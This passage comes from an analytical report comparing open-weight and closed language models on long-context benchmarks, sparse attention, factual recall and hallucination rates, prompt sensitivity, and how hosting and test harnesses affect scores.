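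AA-LCR stops at about 100,000 tokens, a tenth of these models' context window. *CorpusQA* (2026) tests similar skills at greater lengths, using questions that require analysing a whole collection of documents. Among 2025 models given 128,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 82.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 80.2% and the open-weight Qwen3-235B-Thinking 78.1%. At a million tokens, Gemini fell to 50.7% and the open-weight MiniMax-M1 scored 11.6%. Among these models, the gap between the best closed and open-weight scores grew from about four points to 39, although each length compares a different pair of models.

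V4-Pro closed much of that gap. It scored 62.0% in DeepSeek's run of CorpusQA at a million tokens, behind Opus 4.6 at 71.7% but ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 53.8%. Opus 4.6's odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times V4-Pro's, compared with about three times on CAISI's overall scale. On this evidence, V4-Pro was no further behind in using long inputs than in general ability.

Medical records may be harder for open-weight models. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests whether a model can answer questions about long, fragmented patient files. An answer passes if it is complete and nothing in it contradicts the record. In late November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led with a pass rate of 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 41.7% each.

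The difficulty seems to be finding everything. GPT-6.2 Sol had the highest accuracy, 98.9%, but was not among the top three for completeness, where the third-place model scored 61.1%. Closed models took the top three places on all three measures. This shows that they lead but not by how much, since an open-weight model in fourth place could be one point behind or twenty.

### Why long inputs are expensive

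Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text. For each token, the model computes how relevant every earlier token is, then combines their contents, weighted by relevance. An input of n tokens therefore needs about n²/2 comparisons, repeated many times across the model's layers. Increasing the input tenfold, from 100,000 tokens to a million, increases the comparisons per repetition a hundredfold, from 5 billion to 500 billion.

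The model also has to store a record of every earlier token, called the key–value cache, to avoid reprocessing the text for every new token. The cache grows in proportion to input length. At a million tokens, it can take up so much of a chip's memory that the chip can serve few users at once.

Sparse attention reduces computation by reading only selected earlier tokens. In DeepSeek's version, which GLM-5 also uses, a small component called an indexer gives every earlier token a rough relevance score, and the main attention mechanism reads only the highest-scoring ones. The indexer still has to check every earlier token, but its comparisons take much less computation. Z.ai estimates that this cuts the computation for attention on long inputs by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

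DeepSeek's V4 models also compress the text before selecting from it. In some layers, each cache entry summarises about four tokens, and the indexer picks the best entries. Other layers use one entry per 128 tokens and read every entry. Both kinds of layer also read the most recent tokens uncompressed.

According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 21 layers of the smaller V4-Flash select 512 entries each, and 20 use the heavier compression. With a million tokens of input, a selecting layer would choose 512 of about 250,000 entries (0.2%), while a heavily compressed layer would read about 7,800 entries. DeepSeek calculates that at this length V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needed.

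Z.ai extended GLM-5.2's window to a million tokens by running the indexer in only one of every four layers and reusing its choices in the other three. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that this cut computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at full length. The Context notes that the change does not shrink the cache to the same degree, so memory becomes the main constraint.

Kimi K3 takes another approach, Kimi Delta Attention. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains that this method compresses the whole history into a fixed-size memory and corrects that memory as each token arrives. K3 combines it with ordinary attention in some layers.

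### Whether sparse attention makes models worse at using long inputs

These shortcuts could explain any weakness of open-weight models on long inputs. If the indexer gives a relevant passage a low score, the main attention mechanism skips it. The risk seems greatest for passages that share no words with the question, and for questions whose answers depend on thousands of small facts. But different layers can select different passages, so a passage missed in one layer may still be used in another.

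To test the idea, Z.ai trained GLM-5's base model with full attention, then converted it to sparse attention with a relatively small amount of further training. It compared the two versions at a context length of 128,000 tokens.

| Test at 128,000 tokens | Full attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|
| Needles, several questions | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Needles, several answers per question | 95.5 | 97.0 |
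| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from different passages) | 66.3 | 63.0 |

Sparse attention did as well or better on three of the four tests. It lost 3.3 points on HotpotQA, which depends most on combining facts and is where the hypothesis predicts a loss, but one small difference could easily be noise.

A second experiment used a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash. With full attention, it scored 79.2% on RULER at 128,000 tokens. With sparse attention, it scored 71.4% when Z.ai trained only the indexer. After Z.ai trained the indexer and the rest of the model together on 150 billion tokens, the sparse model scored 0.35 points below the original at 128,000 tokens and slightly above it at 16,000 to 64,000. The original apparently did not get those extra 150 billion tokens of training, which may have hidden some of the accuracy lost to sparse attention.

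Z.ai's description of the method as "lossless by construction" is too strong, because the eight-point drop shows that a poor selection loses information. Training recovered most of that loss. Methods that need less compute lost more. Z.ai also tried limiting attention to the latest 4,096 tokens in alternate layers of GLM-9B, and the model's RULER score at 128,000 tokens fell from 75.3% to 44.9% even after further training. Two methods that use a fixed-size memory lost 8 and 11 points.

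Sharing the indexer between layers also has a limit. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) tested this on GLM-5. Running the indexer in a quarter of the layers, the same share as in GLM-5.2, made no clear difference to RULER scores. Running it in a sixteenth cut the score by 61%, or by 7% when the researchers used distillation to train the model for the change.

K3 uses a fixed-size memory in many of its layers and still came first on AA-LCR, which is further evidence against a large effect. The steep declines of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are inconclusive, because their developers have not published how their attention works and both models may use similar shortcuts.

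Sparse attention thus seems to do little harm up to 128,000 tokens if developers train the model for it. Z.ai's experiments did not go beyond that length. DeepSeek's report describes V4-Pro's recall as very stable up to 128,000 tokens and visibly worse after that, but does not compare the model with a full-attention version. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the decline comes from compression rather than other causes, such as having fewer very long documents to train on.

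### Settings, hosts and missing comparisons

How someone runs a model can matter more than its attention design. V4-Pro scored 44.7 on DeepSeek's MRCR 1M with reasoning switched off and 83.5 at the highest reasoning setting. Its CorpusQA score rose from 35.6% to 62.0% with the same change. Comparing V4-Pro without reasoning to a closed model with reasoning would therefore show a large gap that had little to do with open weights.

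Hosting companies can also set a shorter window than the model supports. They have a financial reason to do so, because a long input occupies memory that could serve several other customers. *You don't need long context* (2026) treats window size as one factor in how much work a busy server can do, and tests GLM-5.2 with windows of up to a million tokens. V4-Pro's highest reasoning setting needs a window of at least 384,000 tokens, according to Hugging Face, so customers of a host with a lower limit could not reproduce DeepSeek's best results.

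A host may also compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. DeepSeek already releases most of V4-Pro's weights in a 4-bit format and trained the model to work with it, but further compression by a host could reduce accuracy. *How far behind are open models?* warns that subtle faults at hosts are hard to detect. It is unclear how often hosts shorten windows or compress models, and how much this lowers scores on long inputs.

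The newest models have too few results at a million tokens to show whether open-weight or closed models lead, or by how much. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.3 scored 98.5% on eight-needle MRCR at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, compared with 81.5% for GPT-5.5. But AnotherWrapper's *OpenAI MRCR v2 8-needle (256K-512K)* listed no other model, open-weight or closed, with a score at that length in September 2026. DeepSeek's own comparison left out GPT-5.4 because OpenAI's API failed on many queries, and it gave no long-context scores for Kimi K2.6 or GLM-5.1.

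## Breadth of knowledge and hallucination

Breadth of knowledge is how many facts a model can recall from its training alone, without documents or a search engine. It is separate from the ability to find a fact in a long document. When recall fails, a model can decline to answer, or it can hallucinate, presenting a false answer as true. A model with narrow knowledge may therefore hallucinate less than one with broad knowledge if it usually declines when recall fails and the other usually answers anyway.

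People also use "hallucination" for a summary that contradicts its source. That error has a different cause, because the model had the right information in its input. GPT-6.2 Sol almost never contradicted the record in the test of patient files described above, but that test does not measure how many medical facts the model can recall unaided.

### Two models that know the same amount

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and two models each know 50 of the answers. The first model guesses on the remaining 50 and gets them all wrong. The second declines to answer 40 of those and gets the other 10 wrong.

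| Measure | Guessing model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong answers out of all questions | 50% | 10% |
| Wrong answers out of questions it did not get right | 100% | 20% |
| Wrong answers out of answers it gave | 50% | 17% |

The two models have the same accuracy. Testers use both of the last two rows as a "hallucination rate", so the guessing model's rate could be reported as 100% or 50%. The 100% figure divides its wrong answers by the questions it did not get right, which measures how readily it guesses when it does not know. The 50% figure divides them by all the answers it gave, which measures how often its answers are false.

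### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) attribute hallucination partly to the way benchmarks score answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability q of being right therefore scores q points on average, while declining to answer scores zero. Even a guess with a one in a hundred chance of being right raises the expected score, so developers who train and select models for accuracy will tend to end up with models that guess.

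If a wrong answer loses k points, a guess with probability q of being right earns q − k(1 − q) points on average, which is above zero only when q is greater than k/(1 + k). Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right when the penalty is one point, or more than 75% likely when it is three points.

SimpleQA, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, applies a milder correction. It consists of short factual questions with a single answer each, and SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of them from Google researchers. Graders mark each response as right, wrong or not attempted. The main score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions that the model gets right and the share of attempted questions that it gets right. The guessing model above would score 50% and the cautious one 62.5%. But a further guess still raises the score whenever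 its chance of being right is more than half the current score, so a model at 50% gains by guessing whenever it is more than 25% sure.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has a stronger penalty and covers more specialised knowledge. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous, too easy or dependent on the wording of one document. To answer one question, a model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

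The model gets no documents or tools and is told to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coal question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

The Omniscience Index is 100 × (correct − incorrect)/all questions, so it runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer cancels out a right one, while partial answers and refusals count as zero. The guessing model in the example would score 0 and the cautious one 40. A model that declined every question would also score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch. The most cautious model tested still attempted 42% of the questions.

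The benchmark also reports accuracy and a hallucination rate, which is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. The table shows results for four closed models when the benchmark launched in November 2025. Jackson and colleagues published the accuracy of each model, the index for Claude Opus 4.1 and the hallucination rates of the other three. The remaining figures follow from the formulas. The second-to-last column leaves out partially correct answers.

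| Model | Accuracy | Wrong, out of all questions | Hallucination rate (wrong, out of those not right) | Wrong, out of right and wrong answers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% | about −10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% | about −6 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest hallucination rate of the four by the benchmark's definition. But it gets so few questions right that more than half of the answers it gives are wrong, the highest share of the four. A developer could therefore present it as the most or the least reliable model in the table, depending on the denominator used.

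### Results for open-weight models

The open-weight models' scores varied widely at launch. Jackson and colleagues found that MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did well on general ability but hallucinated so often that they scored poorly on the index. Meta's much older Llama 3.1 405B had one of the better scores. It knew less than the leading closed models but declined to answer more often, and it beat both the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking and the closed Grok 4 Fast, which were stronger in general.

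A tendency to guess seems to depend more on how the developer trains the model than on whether the weights are public. OpenAI's closed GPT-5 and open-weight gpt-oss-120b both guessed often. Anthropic's models had low hallucination rates whether their knowledge was broad, like Opus 4.1's, or limited, like Haiku 4.5's.

Later results, from when GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's leading model, suggest that the most knowledgeable models are not the most cautious. Artificial Analysis listed closed models in the top three places for accuracy, with GPT-5.5 scoring 57% and 56% at two settings and Gemini 3 Pro scoring 56%. The lowest hallucination rates were 17% and 22%, for two versions of xAI's closed Grok 4.20, followed by 25% for Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.5-Pro. An open-weight model could thus be among the most cautious available, but caution does not imply broad knowledge, as Haiku 4.5 shows. The top-three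 list also does not show how far the best open-weight model trailed on accuracy.

Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 1.1 of the test and now calls the combined result a net score. The test also counts toward version 5.0 of the company's Intelligence Index. According to Raschka's *aa intelligence index*, accuracy on the test makes up 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination makes up 5%. A model that trails by 20 points on accuracy would therefore lose only two points on the overall index, which it could easily make up with higher coding scores.

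### Why knowledge may lag while reasoning catches up

One method of reasoning works on many problems, but a model must learn each arbitrary fact, such as a judge's birthday, separately. It needs enough parameters to store these facts, and it must usually see a fact several times in training to recall it reliably. Kalai and colleagues argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has not yet been trained to be more cautious should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

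Distillation could widen the difference, because a stronger model's worked solutions contain only the facts that happened to come up. *COLE*, a French benchmark (Beauchemin, Tremblay et al., 2025), offers a small piece of evidence. GPT-4.1-mini, probably a distilled model, scored higher overall than GPT-4.1 but did worse at matching Quebec expressions to their meanings (82.8% against 86.7% on 4,633 questions). GPT-4.1's overall score was low because it scored zero on two tasks that required copying an answer exactly from a passage.

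*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test, because the same models answered questions that depend on recall and others that depend on reasoning. Its 718 questions come from 38 Islamic legal texts that span 1,200 years and seven schools of law. OpenAI's o3 graded the answers against an expert's reference answers. The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers when the prompt included worked examples.

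| Task | Questions | Average of four closed models | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a text's author | 48 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 47.9 |
| List the conditions for a ruling | 34 | 38.2 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| Explain the reason for a ruling | 63 | 74.6 | 76.2 | 66.7 |

DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, matched the closed models at explaining rulings but trailed them by 25 points on authors and 18 points on conditions. The theory predicts this pattern, but the samples are small, and a good general account of legal principles may be enough for the explanation task. About a third of the author questions also contained a deliberate mistake about who wrote the text, and R1 was more likely than the closed models to accept such mistakes.

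Worked examples did not make up for the missing knowledge. Across all nine models, they changed the share of correct answers by an average of only 0.1 percentage points. Some models gained up to four points, and others lost nearly as much. Examples can show a model the form an answer should take, but they cannot supply the contents of a book it did not learn.

Kimi K3 is a good test of whether size is the main obstacle. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, close to the 3 trillion that Elon Musk has given for Grok 4. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4's size and the compute used in its initial training might explain why it led on accuracy at launch. If parameter count matters most, K3 should recall about as many facts as large closed models.

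K3's low rank in mortgage tax, mentioned earlier, does not prove that it lacks the facts, because that test requires more than recall. But if it does, a shortage of parameters is an unlikely reason. Its developers may have had fewer texts on the subject, or too little compute to train on them repeatedly.

### Small open-weight models against large closed ones

Studies of less common knowledge often report a wide gap between open-weight and closed models. Many compare the average for open-weight models, including small ones, with the average for the largest closed models. The gap may then reflect model size, and it does not show how far the best open-weight model trails.

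**Islamic law.** The text of Elmahjub and colleagues' paper gives average hallucination rates of 22% for closed models and 36% for open-weight ones. The paper's results for individual models give a wider gap, 24% against 44%, and its chart also shows the 44%. The paper counts an answer as a hallucination if it is wrong, or if it is partly right but contains something invented. The rates are shares of all answers, including correct ones, so they can't be compared with those from AA-Omniscience.

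The closed group consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The five open-weight models included Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 8 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b. Both hallucinated in more than 57% of their answers. Without these two, the average hallucination rate of the open-weight group falls to 35%, and its gap with the closed group narrows from 20 percentage points to 11.

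Open-weight models still hallucinated more than closed ones. The best open-weight model on this measure, Llama 4 Maverick, hallucinated in 32% of its answers, compared with 28% for the worst closed model. Part of the gap may be due to release dates, since DeepSeek R1 came out eight months before Claude Sonnet 4.5. The averages also give each of the 13 tasks equal weight, so a task with five questions counts as much as one with 267.

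Most of the 20-point gap came from the open-weight models knowing less, not from guessing more readily. The closed models gave fully correct answers 64% of the time and the open-weight ones 43%. Among the questions they did not get fully right, the closed models hallucinated on 67% and the open-weight ones on 77%. If the open-weight models had also hallucinated on 67% of these questions, their overall hallucination rate would have fallen only from 44% to about 38%. Each model declined to answer fewer than 4% of all questions.

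Open-weight models were also worse at rejecting false information in a question. One question, for example, described a Hanafi legal work as a major text of the rival Maliki school. When given worked examples, the closed models accepted 8% to 25% of 51 such premises, while the open-weight models accepted 41% to 86%. Rejecting a false premise requires contradicting the user as well as having the relevant knowledge, so this result does not measure knowledge alone.

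Beauchemin and colleagues tested 95 models on 23 French tasks, but they misclassified some of the models as open-weight or closed. They reported that closed models took the top 23 places and that the best open-weight model, Qwen3-Max, scored 49.1, 21 points behind GPT-5-mini at 70.1. Alibaba has not released Qwen3-Max's weights, and the paper's appendix lists the model as private. The appendix also lists two DeepSeek models and gpt-oss-120b as private, although anyone can download them.

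With the labels corrected, the best open-weight model is DeepSeek-chat, which scored 65.2, 5 points behind GPT-5-mini and ahead of the full-size GPT-5. The two copying tasks helped DeepSeek-chat, since several closed models scored zero on them. Without those tasks, the other DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-reasoner, trails Claude Sonnet 4 by about 6 points, so a gap of roughly 5 to 6 points seems fairly robust.

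The models the researchers ran on their own computers had at most about 32 billion parameters. The best of these, Qwen3-14B, scored 45.2, which is 20 points below DeepSeek-chat. That gap between two open-weight models is nearly as large as the one the study reported between open and closed models. Some of the low scores may not reflect knowledge. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 29.7, below the 31.2 that random answers would score, while the larger gpt-oss model scored 62.0 through an API.

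The Quebec expressions are the part of the test closest to rare-fact recall. The study found that most open-weight models did little better than chance at choosing among ten definitions, and suggested that closed developers had richer training data from Quebec. Yet DeepSeek-chat got 83.9% right, the same as GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4 led with 93.5%, which put it 9.6 points ahead of DeepSeek-chat but much further ahead of most open-weight models.

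**Irish.** *Irish-BLiMP* (McGiff, Tran and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,020 pairs of Irish sentences written by fluent speakers. Models had to pick the grammatical sentence in each pair, so guessing would score 50%. Three closed models averaged 68.8% and seven open-weight models averaged 50.7%, while native speakers scored 90.1%.

The labels are correct here, but the largest open-weight model tested had 120 billion parameters, and the study did not include DeepSeek's or Moonshot's large models. The study also scored closed models on their replies, but scored open-weight models by comparing the probabilities they assigned to the letters A and B. A model might have learned the grammar and still do badly at choosing between letters.

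This may have happened to Llama 4 Scout. It scored 47.2% with no examples and 68.7% with five, about the closed models' average with none. Five pairs of sentences are unlikely to have taught it much Irish, so it probably knew more than its first score suggested. GPT-5 also improved, from 73.5% to 81.1%, but its lead over Scout shrank from 26 points to 12.

**Changing software.** A model's knowledge can also go out of date. Qiskit, a software library for programming quantum computers, changed many of its commands between versions. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (Rasyidi and Faiz, 2026) asked models to write code for a named version, then ran the code on that version. Models had three attempts at each of 50 tasks. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed for some of the models.

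| Model | Version 0.43 (2023) | Version 1.3 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.0 | 43.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.3 | 26.7 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 36.0 | 22.7 | 40.0 |
| Kimi K2 (open-weight) | 56.7 | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 51.7 | 34.7 | 42.7 |

Kimi K2 trailed Claude Opus 4.7 by 35 points on the newest version, but on version 1.3 it matched Opus 4.7 and beat GPT-5.4 by 15 points. Kimi K2 is also about nine months older than Opus 4.7. Both open-weight models in the table beat GPT-5.4 Nano, a small closed model, on every version, which again suggests that size matters more than whether the weights are public.

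Scores on version 1.3 were low partly because code that worked but triggered a warning about outdated commands did not count as a pass. The stronger models often failed this way. Some models also seemed to ignore the version they had been given. Only 25% of the code that GPT-5.4 wrote for version 1.3 in OpenAI's Codex tool passed on that version, but 69% of it passed on version 2.0.

### How far search makes up for missing knowledge

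Many products let a model search the web before it answers, which should help models that know less the most. Search improves factual accuracy, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-generated summary of Google's FACTS Leaderboard study. The best models in that study still got about a third of facts wrong.

In an earlier study that Elmahjub and colleagues summarise, two legal research tools that look up sources before answering hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without access to documents. GPT-4 answered 49% of questions accurately and hallucinated on 43%. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33%, but was accurate on only 42%, less than GPT-4.

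A model can still answer wrongly when it has the right document. When code written for one version of Qiskit failed on a newer one, Rasyidi and Faiz gave models the error message and notes on what had changed. They repaired between 19% and 59% of the failures. Several models fixed every failure on version 2.0, while some fixed almost none on version 1.3.

A model must also recognise when to search. In the example of 100 questions, suppose each model searches only when it would otherwise decline, and 90% of searches lead to the right answer. The cautious model would search 40 times and raise its accuracy from 50% to 86%. The guessing model would never search, so it would stay at 50%. Caution is therefore more valuable when a model has tools, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but low hallucination rates may suit tool use.

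Stored knowledge still matters when a model can search. A model that does not recognise an acronym may search for the wrong thing, and one that knows a subject well needs fewer searches. Some organisations also choose open-weight models so they can run them on computers with no internet connection, where they have to supply their own documents or depend on what the model can recall.

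## Sensitivity to wording and to how a model is run

A model's prompt sensitivity is how much its score changes when someone rewords or reformats a task without changing its meaning. A model is sensitive if, for example, it can list the prime numbers below 50 but fails when asked which numbers under 50 are prime. Developers usually test their models with prompts that suit those models, so a very sensitive model could match its rivals' benchmark scores at launch and still do worse for ordinary users.

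A model's answers can also vary when the prompt stays the same. Models normally pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick the most likely token, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found that models running on cloud services gave somewhat different answers from one run to the next. One right answer to the original question and one wrong answer to a paraphrase are therefore weak evidence that the wording caused the difference. To measure prompt sensitivity, a tester must ask each version several times and check whether scores differ more between wordings than between repeated runs.

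Resistance to deliberate attack is separate from sensitivity to harmless prompt changes, because an attacker searches for the input that does the most damage. CAISI could not hijack GLM-5.2 with any of the publicly known attacks it tried, which hide malicious instructions in emails and documents, but a harmless change of prompt lowered the model's mathematics scores.

### Average success and consistency

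Testers can summarise repeated attempts in three ways. If a model solves task i with probability pᵢ, and attempts are independent, then over k tries:

- average success (pass@1) is the mean of pᵢ
- success in at least one try (pass@k) is the mean of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ
- success in every try (written passᵏ) is the mean of pᵢᵏ

Suppose two models both average 90%. One is predictable and solves the same 90% of the tasks on every run, while the other is erratic and has a 90% chance of solving any given task on each run.

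| Measure over five tries | Predictable model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success | 90% | 99.999% |
| Success every time | 90% | 59% |

Over five tries, any model that averages 90% will have an all-correct score between 59%, like the erratic model, and 90%, like the predictable one. The average doesn't show where in that range the score falls. Over ten tries, the erratic model's all-correct score drops to 35%, while the predictable model's stays at 90%.

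The erratic model is more useful when a program can check the answers, because it can try again after a failure. Retrying helps attackers in the same way. Even without a check, taking the majority answer from five tries would make the erratic model right at least 99% of the time. The predictable model is better for a job that runs unattended many times, provided someone can find out in advance which tasks it fails.

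### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly in all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers.

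The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. All five solved every family at least once in four tries, so they were able to solve them all but did not do so consistently.

The drop would have been larger if mistakes had fallen at random. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, got 97.8% of single answers right. If its mistakes had been independent across the 16 answers in each family, it would have passed 70% of families. It passed 92.4%, so its mistakes must cluster in a small number of families. In this respect it is more like the predictable model than the erratic one.

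The all-correct score is still very sensitive to single errors. The testers ran each question six times. Under the standard formula for estimating a four-try score from six attempts, one wrong answer lowers the estimated chance of four correct answers from 100% to about 33%.

The all-correct score combines variation between repeated runs with differences between variants, so the test does not isolate prompt sensitivity. The variants can also change the picture or the set of objects, not just the wording. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with errors on text.

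The results do not show whether open-weight models are less consistent. The paper's main comparison covers twelve models, four each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and every named model with a reported score is closed. The twelve models range from 18.6% to 92.4% on the all-correct measure. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on long tasks, scored 73.7%. Consistency therefore varies widely among leading developers' models even when they do not differ in openness.

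Anyone who adds open-weight models to this comparison will need to allow for how the researchers chose the questions. They kept an original question only if at least one of five closed models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The test therefore concentrates on the weak points of those models, which could make models from other developers look better than they are. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) also reports that 79 of the 136 families include images. A model that accepts only text could not attempt those families, which make up more than half the test.

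### What happens when testers change the wording

The clearest measurement of prompt sensitivity in a leading open-weight model comes from CAISI's mathematics tests of GLM-5.2. Using a prompt recommended by Z.ai, CAISI told the model to give an explanation, then an exact answer, then its confidence as a percentage. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without that prompt.

A drop of that size could have made GLM-5.2 look worse at mathematics than Claude Opus 4.8. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on the OTIS AIME problems, against 97.1% for Opus 4.8. Taking 5% to 10% off GLM-5.2's score puts it between 89% and 94%, which turns a tie into a deficit of about 3 to 8 points.

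The prompt may have improved the model's reasoning by making it explain its answer. Or it may only have made the final answer easier for the grader to find, in which case GLM-5.2 was equally good at mathematics with and without it. GLM-5.2's score depended on the prompt, but CAISI doesn't report how much the closed models' scores did, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.2 was more sensitive than its rivals.

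A broader study of paraphrasing found little effect, though it measured opinions rather than ability. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave eight models an 18-item questionnaire about how they see the world, then a version with every item reworded. Each model completed the reworded version ten times. The models' average scores on the two versions correlated at 0.99. Individual answers may have changed more, since the scores are averaged over several items and many runs.

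The same study found larger differences between repeated answers. Claude Opus 5's answers conflicted 5% of the time and those of the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash 21% of the time, the lowest and highest rates of the eight models. This is consistent with open-weight models being less steady, but the difference could also be due to size, since V4 Flash is the smaller, cheaper member of its family and Opus 5 was one of Anthropic's strongest models. A model can also give different answers to a question with no right answer and still be reliable at arithmetic.

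There is therefore little evidence that the best open-weight models are more sensitive to paraphrase than the best closed ones. A good test would compare open and closed models of similar size and release date, give each model several wordings of the same problems, and run each wording enough times to separate its effect from chance.

### Hosting faults and wrong settings

The developer of a closed model has already chosen most of its settings before a tester sends it questions. With an open-weight model, someone else may have to choose them, and a mistake can look like a weakness in the model. For example, if the output limit is too low, the model runs out of space before it reaches an answer. An agent may lose track of its plan if the software deletes its earlier reasoning between steps.

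Such faults may affect private tests more than public ones. In *How far behind are open models?*, Ihle and colleagues explain that testers with secret questions may avoid sending them to a Chinese developer's own service. Ihle, METR and Epoch AI instead use outside hosts that promise not to keep the data. If those hosts run a model slightly badly, it will score lower on private tests, and the gap will look larger than it is. This could account for some of the extra lag the study found on private benchmarks, but nobody has measured how much. Testers can look for such faults by comparing several hosts.

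CAISI guarded against this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. Those settings covered input and output length, the randomness of token choice, the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question), and the amount of reasoning. CAISI also kept the model's earlier reasoning available during a task.

CAISI used a compressed copy of the weights in the FP8 format, which stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16. It chose this version because Z.ai seems to serve it to its own users. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's GPQA Diamond and AIME scores, which suggests that neither the compression nor a configuration error hurt the model's performance much.

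That check would catch a serious fault but could miss a moderate one. If a fault cut GLM-5.2's odds of success by a quarter on every task, its GPQA Diamond score would fall from 91.4% to about 88.9%, a change within the test's margin of error. Its PortBench score of 41.7% would fall by about 7 points. Tests near saturation are poor at detecting lost ability for the same reason they are poor at separating two models.

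On PortBench, GLM-5.2 would trail Opus 4.8 by 12 points and GPT-5.5 by 29 even with a 7-point correction, so hosting is unlikely to explain most of the gap. CAISI warns that people who use GLM-5.2 through an API may get different results from CAISI's.

### Harnesses and limits on effort

Two competent testers can also get different scores from the same model. One reader of *How far behind are open models?* compared results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. CAISI measured GPT-5.5 at 79%, while the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured it at 85%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 63% and about 69%.

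CAISI scored the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro at 46%, 33 points below the score it gave GPT-5.5. Comparing CAISI's score for V4 Pro with the foundation's score for GPT-5.5 would give a gap of 39 points, and the extra six would come entirely from using two different testers.

Benchmark comparisons often mix scores from different testers and setups. *How far behind are open models?* includes an audit of its 17 benchmarks, written by Claude Opus 4.7 and lightly edited by the researchers. The audit found that a single independent tester had run every model in comparable conditions for only six of them. For four others, most scores came from developers or outside submissions, or from setups that varied between models.

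CAISI's own SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers'. CAISI suggests differences in the system prompt, harness and token budget as the likely reasons. Its budget uses weighted tokens, which count

output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input includes everything the model rereads at each step. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens and reads 200,000 tokens of new material. If it takes 50 steps and rereads an average of 100,000 tokens at each, it uses 246,000 weighted tokens. If it takes 200 such steps to do the same work, it uses 546,000, which exceeds CAISI's limit of 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified. A model that works in many small steps can therefore reach the limit before finishing a task that an equally able model completes in a few large steps.

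### How a message limit changed the results on CTI-REALM

*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such a limit directly. In CTI-REALM, a test of defensive security work, an agent reads a report about a cyberattack, identifies the attackers' techniques, finds and searches the relevant computer logs, and writes a rule to detect similar attacks. The study ran 19 open-weight and seven closed models on the same 50 tasks in the same harness.

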